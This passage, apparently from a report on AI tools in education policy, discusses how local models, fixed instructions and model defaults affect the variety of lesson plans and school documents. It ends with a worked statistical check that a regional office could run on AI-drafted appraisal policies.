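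Neither evaluation shows whether students learned more, but a randomised trial in Bogotá may. IPA's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* describes the trial, which looks at mathematics teaching and students' learning in 72 public schools, some of which received an AI lesson planner. Comparing lessons from schools with and without the planner could also show whether it makes lessons more alike.

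### Training or choosing a local model

Adding Chinese state media to a model's training text changed its political answers, so training a model on a ministry's archive might change the model's assumptions about schools. But the archive has to be digital. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026) cites research that identified a shortage of digitised text and speech as a major obstacle for Ghanaian languages.

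Karnataka's planner included a local model, but only for translation. The team further trained Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, on material that included matched sentences from English and Kannada textbooks and examples from local teachers. Curators still edited 94.4% of the sections in 26 Kannada plans. For example, the translator had called India's independence movement a "freedom fight", where the textbooks use "freedom struggle". GPT-4o had already written the lessons in English, so this tested the local model's language, not whose ideas about teaching the plans contained. The translator's training material also included sentences generated by another model, which is one way outside habits can get into a local model.

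Fixed instructions are cheaper than training and apply to every user. They can have large effects, as the instruction to give only one answer did in the audit of legal assumptions. *GenAITEd Ghana* describes a system for teacher education whose fixed instructions keep all its output in line with the national curriculum and institutional rules. That should make the output more Ghanaian, but it also gives every college in Ghana the same starting point.

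### Distinct countries with similar schools

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose teachers in two countries use the same four kinds of lesson equally often. The effective number of kinds is 4 in each country and 4 in the two countries together. Each country's education ministry then introduces a tool that produces only one kind of lesson, a different kind in each country. If teachers follow the tools, the effective number falls to 1 within each country and 2 across both. The two countries then have no kind of lesson in common, but students who change schools within either country get the same kind of lesson at both schools.

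A study that compared only national averages would find that the countries had become more distinct but miss the loss of variety within each one. That loss may matter more to a teacher whose class doesn't fit the national plan. Teachers in Karnataka liked examples from their own state, such as metal rusting faster in salty coastal air. Some also said that examples from unfamiliar parts of the state weren't always meaningful to their students.

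The right amount of sameness depends on the document. If a low evaluation score can reduce a teacher's pay, teachers have good reason to want the same appeal rights in every school. There is less reason for every school to use the same observation questions. A ministry could fix the appeal rights in its tool and leave the questions blank for schools to write. It would also need to protect the blank section, because a busy head teacher could paste it into a chatbot and get the model's default questions.

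### A check an institution could run

An institution can measure its own exposure to a default with a small test. Suppose a regional education office has 20 appraisal policies that its schools wrote before anyone there used a language model. The office asks a model to draft 40 more, using the request its staff normally type. Two readers who don't know where each policy came from then record whether it gives teachers individual targets. They find targets in 34 of the 40 drafts (85%) and 8 of the 20 earlier policies (40%).

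The gap is 45 percentage points, but another 40 drafts and another 20 policies would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary:

standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 20) = √(0.0032 + 0.0120) ≈ 0.123

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap:

0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.123 = 0.21 to 0.69

The model's drafts therefore probably include targets more often than the region's earlier school policies did, by 21 to 69 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the earlier policies. Increasing the number of drafts from 40 to 400 would narrow the interval only to 23 to 67 points, while finding 20 more earlier policies, with the same share including targets, would narrow it to 26 to 64.

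The calculation treats every document as independent. If several schools had copied one template, the 20 policies would contain less information than 20 independent ones, and the true uncertainty would be greater than calculated. The office should also decide which assumptions to count before reading the drafts. If it checked 20 assumptions on which drafts and old policies didn't really differ, it should expect about one of the 20 intervals to exclude zero by chance.

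The office could repeat the check after adding its old policies to the request or switching models. If targets then appeared in 50% of the drafts, the change would have removed most of the gap. This would test a remedy on the kind of document the office writes, which none of the studies above did.

A smaller gap between the drafts and the old policies isn't always better. Suppose the readers had counted policies that let teachers appeal against a low score, and had found them in 85% of the drafts and 40% of the old policies. Bringing the drafts closer to the old policies would then remove a protection that most of the region's schools had left out. Even if there were no gap, the drafts and the old policies could share a bad assumption. The office can learn from the count that the model tends to include targets, but whether to keep them is for its teachers and head teachers to debate.
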